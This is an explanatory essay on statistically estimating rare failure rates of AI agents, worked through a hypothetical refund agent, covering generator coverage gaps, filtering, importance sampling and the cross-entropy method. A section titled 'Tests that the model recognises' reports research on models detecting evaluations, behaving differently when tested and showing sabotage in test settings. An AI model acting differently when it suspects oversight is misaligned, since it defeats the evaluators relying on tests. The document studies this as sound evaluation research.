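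A second measure, the chi-square divergence, uses the ratio w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), which shows how many times more common a task is in real use than in the suite. It is the variance of w over generated tasks, and since w averages 1, χ² = E_Q[w²] − 1. The true failure rate is the average of w over generated tasks, counting only those in F. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

P(F) = E_Q[w·1_F] ≤ √(E_Q[w²] · Q(F)) = √((1 + χ²) · Q(F)).

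With χ² = 1, the bound is 0.45%. A slightly sharper argument lowers it to 0.32%, and some pairs of distributions reach that value. The square root makes the bound weak for rare failures. To bring the first bound down to 1 in 100,000, the company would need a failure rate on the suite below 1 in 20 billion, and showing that would take 60 billion tests without a failure.

Generators with the same χ² can understate the failure rate by very different amounts. If half of a generator's tasks are requests that no customer sends, and the other half cover real requests in the right proportions, its χ² is 1 and it understates the failure rate by at most a factor of two. A generator that produces the failing requests 317 times too rarely, and everything else in almost the right proportions, also has a χ² of 1, but it understates the failure rate by a factor of 317.

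Only a cap on the ratio itself gives a proportional bound. If P(x) ≤ B·Q(x) for every task, adding up over the tasks in F gives

P(F) ≤ B · Q(F).

The table applies the three bounds to the refund agent, whose failure rate on the suite is 1 in 100,000.

| What the company knows about its generator | Highest failure rate allowed | Wrong payments a month |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance is 0.01 | 1.0% | 100,100 |
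| Chi-square divergence is 1 | 0.45% | 44,700 |
| No task is more than 3 times too rare (B = 3) | 0.003% | 300 |

All three bounds also hold if the agent fails on a given task only some of the time.

The company can guarantee a cap on B by mixing real requests into the suite. If 10% of the suite consists of fresh random draws from real traffic, no task can be more than ten times rarer in the suite than in real traffic, so B is at most 10. After 300,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on Q(F), the failure rate on the suite, is 1 in 100,000, and the bound on the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. But the 30,000 real requests alone would give the same bound on the true rate. The 270,000 generated requests add nothing to the guarantee unless the company has another reason to believe that its generator covers the requests that cause failures, which a generator can fail to do even if it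 looks realistic on average.

### A request type that the generator omits

Suppose that one customer in 10,000 wants to return a single item from an order that arrived in two deliveries. The agent wrongly pays 10% of these requests because it confuses the deliveries, and it makes no other mistakes. Its failure rate is then 1 in 100,000, and these requests account for all 100 wrong payments a month. If the generator never generates such a request, the suite shows no failures, as with the altered receipts.

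A check against a small sample of real requests will probably miss the problem. The chance that 2,000 random requests contain none of this type is 0.9999^2000, or 82%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one requires about 30,000 requests. The company doesn't have to run the agent on these requests, and it would need ten times as many, 300,000, for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. But it is hard to notice one request among 30,000 that is unlike anything in the suite. The company could match each real request to the most similar generated one, then read the real requests whose matches are least similar.

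This works less well if many small types share the tail. If the same traffic consisted of 100 types, each making up one request in a million, a sample of 30,000 would contain about three of them and miss the rest. The company could then at best estimate the total share of the missed types, and this limit matters again when it extrapolates to larger volumes.

The omission barely changes overall measures of realism. Suppose the generator does write requests about split deliveries, but only once in a million requests. It understates their frequency by a factor of 100, yet χ² is only about 0.01. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap* uses forward KL divergence (the average of ln(P/Q) over real tasks) to detect behaviours that simulators miss. The split-delivery error would add about 0.0004 to it. In that study, two matched sets of real users with coding tasks differed by 0.025, over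 60 times as much.

Real generators can omit much more common types of task. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) compared two sets of questions for a university chatbot in Warsaw. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents, and 89 students supplied 322 questions they had recently needed answered. The academic calendar category accounted for 7.5% of the students' questions and none of the generated ones.

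Generating more questions wouldn't have fixed this. A random 165 of the generated questions covered 93% of the 17 categories that the full set reached, so additional questions mostly covered new documents in the same categories. Kucia and Gawlik also measured the difference in category shares on a scale from 0 to 1 bit, and found 0.203 between the generated questions and the students', but only 0.016 on average between a random 165 generated questions and the full generated set.

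They advise developers to collect 50 to 100 real questions before launch. A sample of 50 would have had only a 2% chance of missing the calendar category, but even a sample of 100 would have a 99% chance of missing a question type as rare as the split deliveries.

### When the generator produces too much of something

A generator can also produce too many of the requests an agent handles badly, which makes the agent look worse than it is. In the earlier example, one request in 20,000 came with an altered receipt, and the agent paid one in five of these. If a generator writes altered receipts into one request in 100, the suite's failure rate is 0.2%, which would mean 20,000 wrong payments a month instead of 100. The company can correct the estimate if it labelled these requests and knows their share of real requests, so overproduction is usually easier to fix than omission.

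In Warsaw, Gemini Notebook produced over four times too many questions about internships and five times too many about theses. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) examined a help system in commercial use that can search its articles directly or first have a language model expand the query. Based on the synthetic queries, over 90% of queries would need the language model, but only 27.8% of real ones did.

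The synthetic queries were longer than real ones in both studies, but this biased the results in opposite directions. In the Warsaw study, the best search method failed to find the right page for 10% of generated questions and 47% of students' questions. In *The Coverage Illusion*, direct search did worse on synthetic queries than on real ones. So a company that knows only that its generated requests are longer than real ones can't tell whether its estimated failure rate is too high or too low.

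Omission and overproduction can also cancel out. Suppose the suite's failure rate of 1 in 100,000 matches the real rate, but all of the suite's failures come from a type of task that causes only one of the 100 real wrong payments each month. The suite omits the type that causes the other 99. After the company fixes the failure it can see, the suite's rate drops to zero, but the real rate falls by only 1%.

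### Repetitive language models

Language models tend to return to a few ideas when prompted many times for the same kind of text. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers were variations on "time is a river", and most of the rest compared time to a weaver. They then had models answer each of 100 open-ended questions 50 times, and measured the similarity between a model's answers to the same question. The average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, whereas answers to unrelated questions score between 0.1 and 0.2.

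Top-p sampling, a common setting, can remove rare tasks altogether. Jiang and colleagues set it to 0.9, so the model chooses each word from the most likely options, whose probabilities add up to 90%, and discards the rest. A request that starts in an unusual way may then have a probability of exactly zero, so the model will never write it, however many tasks it generates. Setting top-p to 1 avoids this, but the model may still write the request far too rarely. Raising the temperature makes unlikely words more likely but tends to produce incoherent text.

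Training after the initial stage may contribute to this bias. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites findings that models have a narrower range of concepts after alignment training and that rigid output formats reduce diversity further. In a preliminary test, *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap* found that one small model imitated users better before this later training than after.

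There is also evidence that models can still produce the missing variety. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 models and found some novel poems among many repetitive ones. For especially unusual prompts, the poems were nearly as diverse as those of human poets. This supports generating many requests and asking explicitly for unusual ones, but it doesn't show that rare requests appear at the right frequency. For example, if the split-delivery type turned up once in 10 million generated requests, it would still be 1,000 times too rare.

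Average diversity is a poor check for this problem. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) measured the average distance between users and found that real users weren't necessarily more varied than recent synthetic ones. A type that makes up one request in 10,000 appears in only one pair in 5,000, so its absence hardly changes the average. A more informative check is to plot the number of distinct types against the number of requests, for both the suite and real requests. If the suite's curve flattens while the real one is still rising, the generator produces fewer types than customers do.

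Seeding from logs is the most direct remedy. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026) started from 13 million searches made in one week on Autotrader UK, a car marketplace. Each search was a set of constraints, such as a make, a maximum price and a mileage limit, and language models turned these into ordinary sentences. The researchers reduced the share of common searches with a power transform. With a square root, for example, a search that is 10,000 times as common as another becomes 100 times as common. A suite of a given size then includes more rare searches, but estimating the failure rate requires weights that undo the change.

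A week of 13 million searches would contain about 1,300 of a type that occurs once in 10,000, so logs of this size can supply tasks far rarer than any small check would find. They won't include types of task that appear only after a new policy, product or agent arrives.

### Generators that share the agent's blind spots

A gap in the generator's coverage affects the estimate only where the agent fails. If gaps and failures are unrelated, many gaps will do no harm. In the worst case, the generator rarely writes the very requests that the agent misunderstands, which is more likely when the same model is both generator and agent.

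Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, tested whether a model has an advantage in translating texts it wrote. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language, in languages with little training data such as Bemba and Aymara, and then translated all the texts into English. An independent program scored the translations. On average, each model ranked between 0.09 and 0.24 places higher, out of three, on its own texts than on the others'. When the model that wrote the texts also graded the translations, its advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places.

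The models also avoided texts they couldn't translate well. When Gemini had to supply a reference translation with each Bemba text, the error score fell from 8.5 to 2.7. A company that asks one model to write both the refund request and the correct decision may lose hard cases in the same way before any test begins.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to ordinary customer service. In a chat task in English and Korean, the bias was close to zero for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 was still biased toward itself. Using more varied texts only partly reduces the bias. In the translation test, GPT-4.1's advantage fell from 0.24 places on a random quarter of the texts to 0.20 on the most varied quarter, while Claude's small advantage disappeared.

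In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) separated three causes of such bias in mathematics and language-understanding tests. Wrong answer keys accounted for 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test, and is marked correct. The choice of topics accounted for 18% and 11%, and the style of the questions for the rest. Most of the bias therefore came from grading, which a company can address without changing the requests.

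A company can check for favouritism by running several agents on suites from several generators and seeing whether each agent does unusually well on its own model's suite. Simulated users can show favouritism in subtler ways. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) made a simulated user give more favourable feedback to one chosen agent. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the researchers' three sets of checks detected it. *UserProxyBench* (2026) reports that the most common failure of simulated users barely shows in the agent's score, so a developer has to grade the simulated user separately.

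Combining several generators is a good remedy in theory. If three generators each write a third of the suite, and at least one produces a type of task at its true frequency, that type will appear in the whole suite at no less than a third of its true frequency. Yuan and colleagues combined generators, had them rephrase one another's questions and corrected the answer keys. The average correlation with results on human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The gains for simulated users were smaller. On coding tasks, mixing the two closest simulators reduced the divergence from real users from 0.246 to 0.226, while two sets of real users differed by 0.028. Adding a similar simulator didn't help.

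The remedy depends on the generators having different gaps, but there is considerable evidence that models make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 among people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

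Choosing models from different developers may not be enough to avoid shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates and found no detectable difference in error correlation between models of the same family and models of different families. Averaging 15 models would have reduced the error by a factor of nearly four if their errors had been independent, but in the main data set it didn't reduce the error at all.

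These studies measure wrong answers rather than missing tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about generators. Suppose that each of three generators has a 20% chance of omitting a given type of task. If they are independent, the chance that all three omit it is 0.8%. If their omissions had a correlation of 0.77, with all three either omitting or including the type together in 77% of cases and behaving independently in the rest, the chance would be about 16%.

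The overlap between two generators' test suites gives a rough estimate of how many failure types both missed. If one suite reveals 40 types, another reveals 30, and 20 types are in both, the standard method for estimating animal populations from two catches gives a total of 40 × 30/20 = 60. The suites found 50 different types, so about ten are still undiscovered. But if the generators tend to miss the same types, their suites overlap more and the estimate is too low. If both generators always omit the same ten types, the estimate excludes all ten.

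People with different experience can fill some of these gaps. The refund company could ask fraud investigators and complaints staff to write the situations that worry them. Their help matters most for dangerous cases, because models have seen few of them. Similarly, AI weather models trained without strong cyclones couldn't forecast them. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) warns that rare conditions and dangerous edge cases are the hardest to generate faithfully, since the model tends to replace them with stereotypes or leave them out.

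However, a case from an expert doesn't come with a frequency. Suppose an investigator describes a type of request, and the agent fails on 10% of requests of that type. If the type makes up one request in 10,000, it causes 100 wrong payments a month, but if it makes up one in a million, it causes one. The company has to search its logs to find how often the type occurs before it can include the result in an estimate.

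### Filters that discard difficult tasks

Most generators produce some broken tasks, so developers filter their output. *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (2026) rejects a question if a second model can't find the expected answer even when given the right documents. This removes ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, but it can also remove sound questions that models find difficult. Difficult questions are hard to separate from broken ones because the two often overlap. In *SPARQ* (2025), generated mathematics problems that a model rarely solved were also much more likely to be invalid. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade conversations, drops its most difficult slice because ambiguous and mislabelled items concentrate there.

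The effect on a rare failure can be large even when the filter removes little. If the filter keeps a share k of all tasks and a share k_F of the tasks on which the agent fails, the measured failure rate is

Q(F) × k_F/k.

Suppose a second model checks the refund requests and rejects those where it disagrees with the expected decision. It keeps 95% of all requests but only 10% of those the agent gets wrong, because it makes most of the same mistakes as the agent. The measured failure rate falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 950,000.

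Filters can also raise the estimated failure rate. *ContextBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, removed tasks that most models solved easily, which cut more tasks than any other step. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) kept only the hardest groups of its accounting tasks. It had already removed 24 tasks with incomplete information, where the right response was to refuse or ask a question. Real users send many such requests. In Kucia and Gawlik's study, annotators couldn't match 49% of the students' questions to a page with the answer, because the questions were ambiguous or needed live or personal information. Every generated question had such a page, so the suite never tested whether the chatbot would decline when it should.

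One simple diagnostic is to change the filter. *DRBENCHER* (2026) replaced the model that filtered its research questions for difficulty and found that 78.8% of the original selection also passed the new filter. The selection of the remaining fifth depended on which model did the filtering. A stronger check is to run the agent on the rejected tasks. In the refund example, the agent fails on about one in 5,600 rejected requests, 18 times its failure rate before filtering.

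The company should therefore keep an unfiltered random sample to measure the failure rate. People need to review only the requests where the agent's decision differs from the expected one. But some of these requests will be broken, meaning they have no right answer, and reviewers may disagree about which. If 1% of the unfiltered requests are broken and the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, reviewers will see up to 1,000 broken requests for every real failure, so even occasional mistakes in telling them apart will distort the measured rate.

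### Networks that produce light tails

A company might also train a network to generate numbers, such as the order amounts in refund requests. Two common kinds of network, normalizing flows and diffusion models, transform normally distributed noise z into an output T(z). Standard versions are Lipschitz, meaning that changing the input by d changes the output by at most L·d, for some constant L. An output above t therefore requires noise of magnitude at least (t − |T(0)|)/L, and the probability of such noise falls roughly as exp(−t²/2L²).

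A distribution is heavy-tailed if E[exp(λX)] is infinite for every λ > 0, meaning its tail decays more slowly than any exponential. *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (2024) gives this definition and cites a proof by Jaini and colleagues that a Lipschitz function can't turn light-tailed noise into heavy-tailed output. *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models* (2025) extends the result to diffusion models. *Financial Tail Risk Beyond Lipschitz Continuity via Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport* (2026) points out that more training data or a different training objective doesn't remove this limit, because the network is still a Lipschitz function of the same noise.

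Suppose that one real order in 100 exceeds $500 and that doubling the threshold cuts the share of orders above it to a quarter, so one in 400 exceeds $1,000. The simplest network, T(z) = Lz, also puts one order in 100 above $500 when L is $215, but it produces an order above $1,000 only about once in 600,000. A real network can be nonlinear and match the amounts that are common in its training data, so its shortfall may begin at a much higher amount. The theorem guarantees that the shortfall begins at some amount but doesn't specify which.

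A histogram of all amounts may not reveal the problem, so the company should compare how many real and generated orders exceed each of several high thresholds. A developer can fix the problem by starting from heavier-tailed noise or using a function that isn't Lipschitz. Heavier-tailed noise causes trouble when the variables have different tails, as amounts and delivery times might. *Stick-Breaking Mixture Normalizing Flows with Component-Wise Tail Adaptation for Variational Inference* (2025) notes that layers that mix the variables can't faithfully preserve a separate tail for each.

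The refund company could more simply fit a generalized Pareto distribution to its largest orders and draw amounts from that. With 10 million requests a month, it has 10,000 amounts above the 99.9th percentile, so it can estimate the tail's shape parameter to within about 0.01 or 0.02, compared with a standard error of 0.22 for the storm modellers, who had 20 observations. But if the company draws amounts separately from the other details of an order, it loses any link between them, as happened with storm tracks and wind shear. These theorems also don't cover language models, which generate text from a fixed list of words and can in principle write any amount, though they may still tend to write typical ones.

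### Tests that the model recognises

Even a suite with the right mix of requests can give the wrong failure rate if the agent behaves differently in tests. It might detect a test from details such as generic customer names or an order database that contains only one order. These details are part of the task, so they count as another difference between P and Q. If the agent can always distinguish tests from real requests, no real task appears in the suite, and the ratio P/Q has no upper bound.

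*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, the models rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. Among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest in each family did best. The experiment did not measure whether models recognise tests without being asked, or whether they act on that recognition.

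The bias can run in either direction. Suppose the refund agent recognises 80% of tests and is more careful in those, wrongly paying one request in a million instead of one in 100,000. The suite's failure rate is then 0.8 × 0.000001 + 0.2 × 0.00001 = 0.0000028, giving an estimate of 28 wrong payments a month when the actual number is 100. A model could also misbehave more in a test because it infers that its actions have no consequences.

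Evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested refused more often and got inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changed little when they said they were being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

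Counting how often a model says it is being tested gives only a lower limit on how often it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models' internal activity and found a signal in each that distinguished test prompts from real ones.

More realistic tests don't always produce more failures. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a study of Google's Gemini agents in which realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to almost zero. Because both changed together, the result doesn't show whether the agents had been reacting to the artificial setting or to the nudges.

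*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a useful way to find out why a model recognises a test. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute took tasks from their own staff's use of a coding agent and ran them in the test environment. If a model recognises these ordinary tasks as tests, the cause must be something in the environment. If it recognises only the scenarios with an opportunity for sabotage, the cause is the task.

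Developers can make the test environment more realistic by using real tools, system prompts and data. Replaying real conversations can bring test recognition close to its level in production traffic, but the replay has to use the right model's text. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues report that every judge found conversations written by Claude more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The difference remained even when another model rewrote up to the last nine messages.

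A model may also recognise a test from the task itself, which is harder to avoid. The institute notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do, so a model has good reason to suspect a test. The refund agent might likewise suspect a test when asked to refund $50,000. This biases the estimate only if the agent suspects a test more or less often than it would if a real customer made the same request. The company can't check this for a request that no customer has yet made, because it has no real cases for comparison.

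## Oversampling dangerous tasks and weighting the results back

The refund company can fill its suite with dangerous requests and still estimate the real failure rate if it knows how the suite's mix of requests differs from real traffic. If altered receipts are 200 times as common in the suite as in real traffic, each wrong payment on such a request counts as 1/200 of a failure. Statisticians call this method importance sampling and the altered mix of tasks the proposal distribution. The company sees more failures per test, so it may need far fewer tests.

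### The weighted estimate

Let P be the target distribution, Q the proposal distribution and p(x) the chance that the agent fails on task x. Each task gets the weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x). Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) leaves the failure rate unchanged:

p = Σ P(x) p(x) = Σ Q(x) w(x) p(x).

The second sum is an average over the proposal. The company can therefore draw n tasks from Q, run the agent once on each and calculate

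p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) fᵢ,

where fᵢ is 1 if the agent fails on task i and 0 if it doesn't. Over many repetitions, p̂ averages out to p, so the estimate is unbiased.

This holds for any proposal that meets the support condition, which requires Q(x) to be above zero for every task that real users send and the agent can fail on. A task that breaks the condition drops out of the second sum, which makes the estimate too low by P(x)p(x). Weights can't correct this, as explained in the previous section.

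The choice of proposal affects the variance of the estimate, which is

(1/n) [Σ P(x)² p(x)/Q(x) − p²].

If the agent either always or never fails on a given task, the ideal proposal samples only the failing tasks, in their natural proportions. Every test then fails and has weight p, so a single test gives p exactly. Building this proposal requires already knowing p and every failing task, but it is still a useful target.

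*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the ideal distribution for sampling tests when an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. It is Q(x) ∝ P(x)√p(x), where P(x) is how often request x occurs in real use and p(x) is the probability that the agent fails on it. If two kinds of request are equally common and the agent fails on 1% of one and 0.01% of the other, the company should test the first kind ten times as often, even though the agent fails on it 100 times as often.

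Importance sampling can therefore help greatly with agent A from the opening section, which always fails on the same few requests. But it can't help with agent C, which has the same small chance of failing on every request, because the ideal proposal distribution is then ordinary traffic. Testers would have to change the distribution of the agent's outputs instead, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does.

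### The refund agent in two strata

The simplest way to oversample is to divide requests into groups, or strata, and choose how many tests to run in each. If π_k is a stratum's share of real requests and p_k is the agent's failure rate within it, the overall rate is

p = Σ π_k p_k.

Suppose a hard stratum makes up one request in 1,000 and the agent wrongly pays 1% of the requests in it. A suite of 10,000 hard requests should produce about 100 failures, enough to estimate the 1% with a standard error of about a tenth of its value. Multiplying the 1% by the stratum's share of requests gives an overall rate of 1 in 100,000, or 100 wrong payments a month. Reaching the same precision with random requests would take 10 million tests.

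The estimate is only as accurate as the hard stratum's assumed share of real requests. If that share is really three in 1,000, the agent makes 300 wrong payments a month, and testing more within the stratum won't reveal the error. The company might estimate the share by labelling 100,000 real requests and finding 100 hard ones. That count also has a standard error of 10%, which brings the combined standard error to about 14%. But if the labelling rule misses two in three hard requests, the estimate will be three times too low however many requests the company labels.

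Suppose the company also runs 10,000 requests from the easy stratum and sees no failures. By the rule of three, the agent could still fail on 3 in 10,000 easy requests, which would mean 3,000 wrong payments a month, 30 times as many as in the hard stratum. Showing that easy requests cause fewer than 100 wrong payments a month would take about 300,000 tests without a failure.

Even a few failures among easy requests greatly reduce the number of tests that stratifying saves. The table shows how many tests the company needs for a 10% standard error on the overall rate, if the hard stratum always causes 100 wrong payments a month. The stratified suite divides its tests optimally, in proportion to π_k√p_k.

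| Wrong payments a month on easy requests | Random tests needed | Stratified tests needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 10,000 | 1,000 times |
| 1 | 9.9 million | 170,000 | 58 times |
| 10 | 9.1 million | 1 million | 9 times |
| 100 | 5 million | 2.7 million | 1.9 times |

With ten wrong payments among easy requests, the best plan is to run ten times as many easy tests as hard ones. In practice the company doesn't know the failure rates in advance, so its savings would be smaller still.

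### Capping the weights

A proposal can meet the support condition and still draw some failing tasks so rarely that their weights are enormous. The usual protection is a defensive mixture, which draws a share λ of the tests from the target distribution and the rest from the proposal:

Q_λ(x) = (1 − λ)Q(x) + λP(x).

Q_λ(x) is at least λP(x), so no weight can exceed 1/λ. When λ = 0.1, this gives the previous section's cap of 10. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses this cap when testing simulated vehicle controllers.

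The cap limits the effect of any single failure, but the suite can still miss a kind of failure. Suppose two types of request each cause 50 wrong payments a month, and the proposal targets the first type but never draws the second. The second type makes up one in 10,000 real requests, and the agent wrongly pays 5% of them. The company runs 10,000 tests with λ = 0.1, so about 1,000 of them are ordinary requests.

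The chance that these include a failure of the second type is only 0.5%. If they don't, the company estimates about 50 wrong payments a month, half the true number. If one such failure appears, it has a weight of 10 and adds 10,000 wrong payments a month to the estimate. The estimate still averages exactly 100 over all repetitions, so it is unbiased even though it is far too low almost every time.

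Confidence bounds need care too. A weighted failure no longer counts as simply 0 or 1, so the rule of three and other binomial bounds don't apply directly. Dietrich and colleagues derive an upper bound that holds with confidence 1 − β for any number of tests:

p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7 ln(2/β)/(3λ(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results. In their simulations of a car braking behind another, this bound approached the true failure rate faster than the ordinary binomial bound did.

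The bound is much less useful for very low rates. Oversampling can greatly reduce the number of tests needed for an estimate without doing the same for a guarantee. At 95% confidence with λ = 0.1, the last term is about 86/n, so the refund company would need 8.6 million tests to bring it below 1 in 100,000, even if none of them failed. With ordinary requests, it would need only 300,000. Part of the difference comes from a conservative formula, but the bound also has to allow for failures that only the ordinary tenth of the suite could find.

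### The cross-entropy method

The company may not know which requests are dangerous. The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the 1990s, learns a proposal from the failures found so far. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, apply it to language models in six steps:

1. Describe each task by a set of parameters, such as names and numbers, and start by drawing each parameter from its ordinary distribution.
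2. Run the model on N tasks and keep the failures.
3. Give each failure the weight P/Q, so that values drawn too often don't count too heavily.
4. For each parameter, calculate each value's share of the total weight.
5. Move the proposal part of the way towards these shares. If ζ is the step size, the new probability is ζ × (weighted share) + (1 − ζ) × (old probability).
6. After several rounds, add a defensive share of ordinary tasks and calculate the weighted estimate.

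The method is named after the quantity it minimises, which measures how far the proposal is from the ideal one. When the proposal draws each parameter independently, the shares in step 4 minimise that quantity.

Suppose 8% of refund requests involve a foreign currency, but 75% of the failures in the first round do. With ζ = 0.1, the next round draws foreign-currency requests with probability 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 14.7%. If the weighted share stays at 75%, the probability reaches 52% after ten rounds.

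The method needs to find some failures before it can learn where they occur. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) discusses this problem. If the refund agent fails on 1 request in 100,000, a first round of 10,000 requests has about a 90% chance of containing no failures, in which case the proposal doesn't change.

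Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues note in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) that the usual version of this method for rare events relies on a graded score of how close each run came to failing. The tester keeps the runs that came closest, then raises the threshold in stages. A car's distance from a collision is such a score. The refund agent's outcome is only "paid" or "declined", but the company might be able to use the probability that the agent assigned to paying.

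Another limitation is that the parameters are drawn independently. If half the failures involve old foreign orders and the other half involve gift cards on partly refunded orders, each of the four factors ends up in about half the tests, so each dangerous pair appears in only about a quarter. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes a remedy from rare-event research, which is to use a mixture of proposals that together cover every dangerous region.

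### Rare mistakes in school arithmetic

Kim and colleagues tested whether language models' failures are concentrated enough for this method to save much work. They turned nine problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, into templates with about 100,000 versions each. A formula gives the correct answer to every version. They tested three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They took the majority vote of 4 to 24 attempts as each model's answer and counted ties as failures.

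Many of the failures came from a single parameter value. On a juggling problem, gpt-oss-20b made 82% of its mistakes when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7, one of 31 possible fractions. In one case it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On a sugar-and-water problem, Qwen made 86% of its mistakes when the water part of the ratio was 1, often because it needlessly converted cups into teaspoons. The failures became more concentrated with more votes, since voting removes occasional slips but not mistakes that a model makes nearly every time.

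The team ran ten rounds of the cross-entropy method and compared it with drawing versions uniformly at random. For confidence intervals of the same width, the savings ranged from 0.95 times (slightly worse than uniform sampling) to 156 times, and most were above 2. The largest came from Gemini with 16 votes on a problem about harvesting fruit, but with four votes the saving on that problem was about 1.1 times. No other combination of model and problem saved more than about 17 times. The method saved almost nothing on a popcorn problem, where Gemini's failures were more common, at 2.59%, and more spread out.

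The estimates also separated models that would look equal on an ordinary test. On a problem about fish attached to a dolphin, whale or shark, with 16 votes, the failure rate was 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.0328% for Gemini and 0.0614% for Qwen. All three are more than 99.9% accurate, and each would more likely than not answer 1,000 versions of the problem without a failure. Qwen still fails 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b, and their 99% confidence intervals don't overlap.

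To keep the experiment manageable, Kim and colleagues collected 16 to 40 answers to every version in advance and drew the votes from those answers. They could then check their estimates against an almost exact failure rate, which a company wouldn't have. The reported savings are for the best combinations of sample sizes for learning and for the final estimate, which a tester wouldn't know beforehand. Kim and colleagues also count each problem as one run regardless of the number of votes, although 16 votes take 16 attempts.

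The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. Nine of the 27 model-problem pairs produced no failures in about 100,000 versions, so the team left them out of the comparison. The lowest rate they estimated from observed failures was 0.017%, which is 17 times the "five nines" failure rate of 0.001%. They expect the method to work less well without voting or for models whose failures are more spread out, and they didn't test larger models.

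The target distribution is also artificial. Kim and colleagues made every parameter value equally likely, without observing how often people ask such questions. The fraction 2/7 appears in about 3% of versions of the juggling problem. If it were three times as common in real use, gpt-oss-20b's failure rate on that problem would be about 2.6 times as high. If it were a tenth as common, the rate would be 73% lower. The three models could therefore rank differently for real users, even though the estimates for the uniform mix are accurate.

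### Earlier work on robots and cars

Researchers used similar methods on simulated robots and cars before they tried them on language models. Uesato and colleagues tested a humanoid that had to remain standing and a driving agent that had to avoid hitting walls. One humanoid fell only once in 110,000 runs, which was too rarely for them to learn from its falls which conditions made it fail. They instead trained a network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions, using runs of weaker versions from earlier in training, which failed more often.

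With this predictor, estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 750 runs instead of 11,000 for the driving agent and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. The savings were larger for finding a first failure, which took 198 times fewer runs for the driving agent and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. The savings differ because one failure is enough to prove that a fault exists, but estimating the rate requires sampling every kind of failure.

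The refund company could similarly train a predictor on the mistakes of an older or smaller model, but it would have to assume that the new agent fails in related ways. Uesato and colleagues warn that if the predictor predicts too low a failure rate for some conditions, an estimate from a limited number of runs will often be below the true rate.

Road traffic adds another difficulty, because each drive contains thousands of small decisions by other drivers. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) found that testers need to change only a few of these decisions, in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to choose when a surrounding car should make a dangerous move, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They removed the uneventful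 moments, which made up more than 99% of the training data, so that the network learned from the few that mattered.

Most of the time, the surrounding cars behave as they do in recorded traffic. When the network changes the odds of a move, the whole drive's weight is multiplied by the move's natural probability divided by its altered probability. On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.32% of altered drives and 0.000016% of natural ones. After weighting, the crash rate from the altered drives matched the natural rate within the precision of the tests. The estimate took about 91,000 drives in altered traffic, compared with 190 million in natural traffic.

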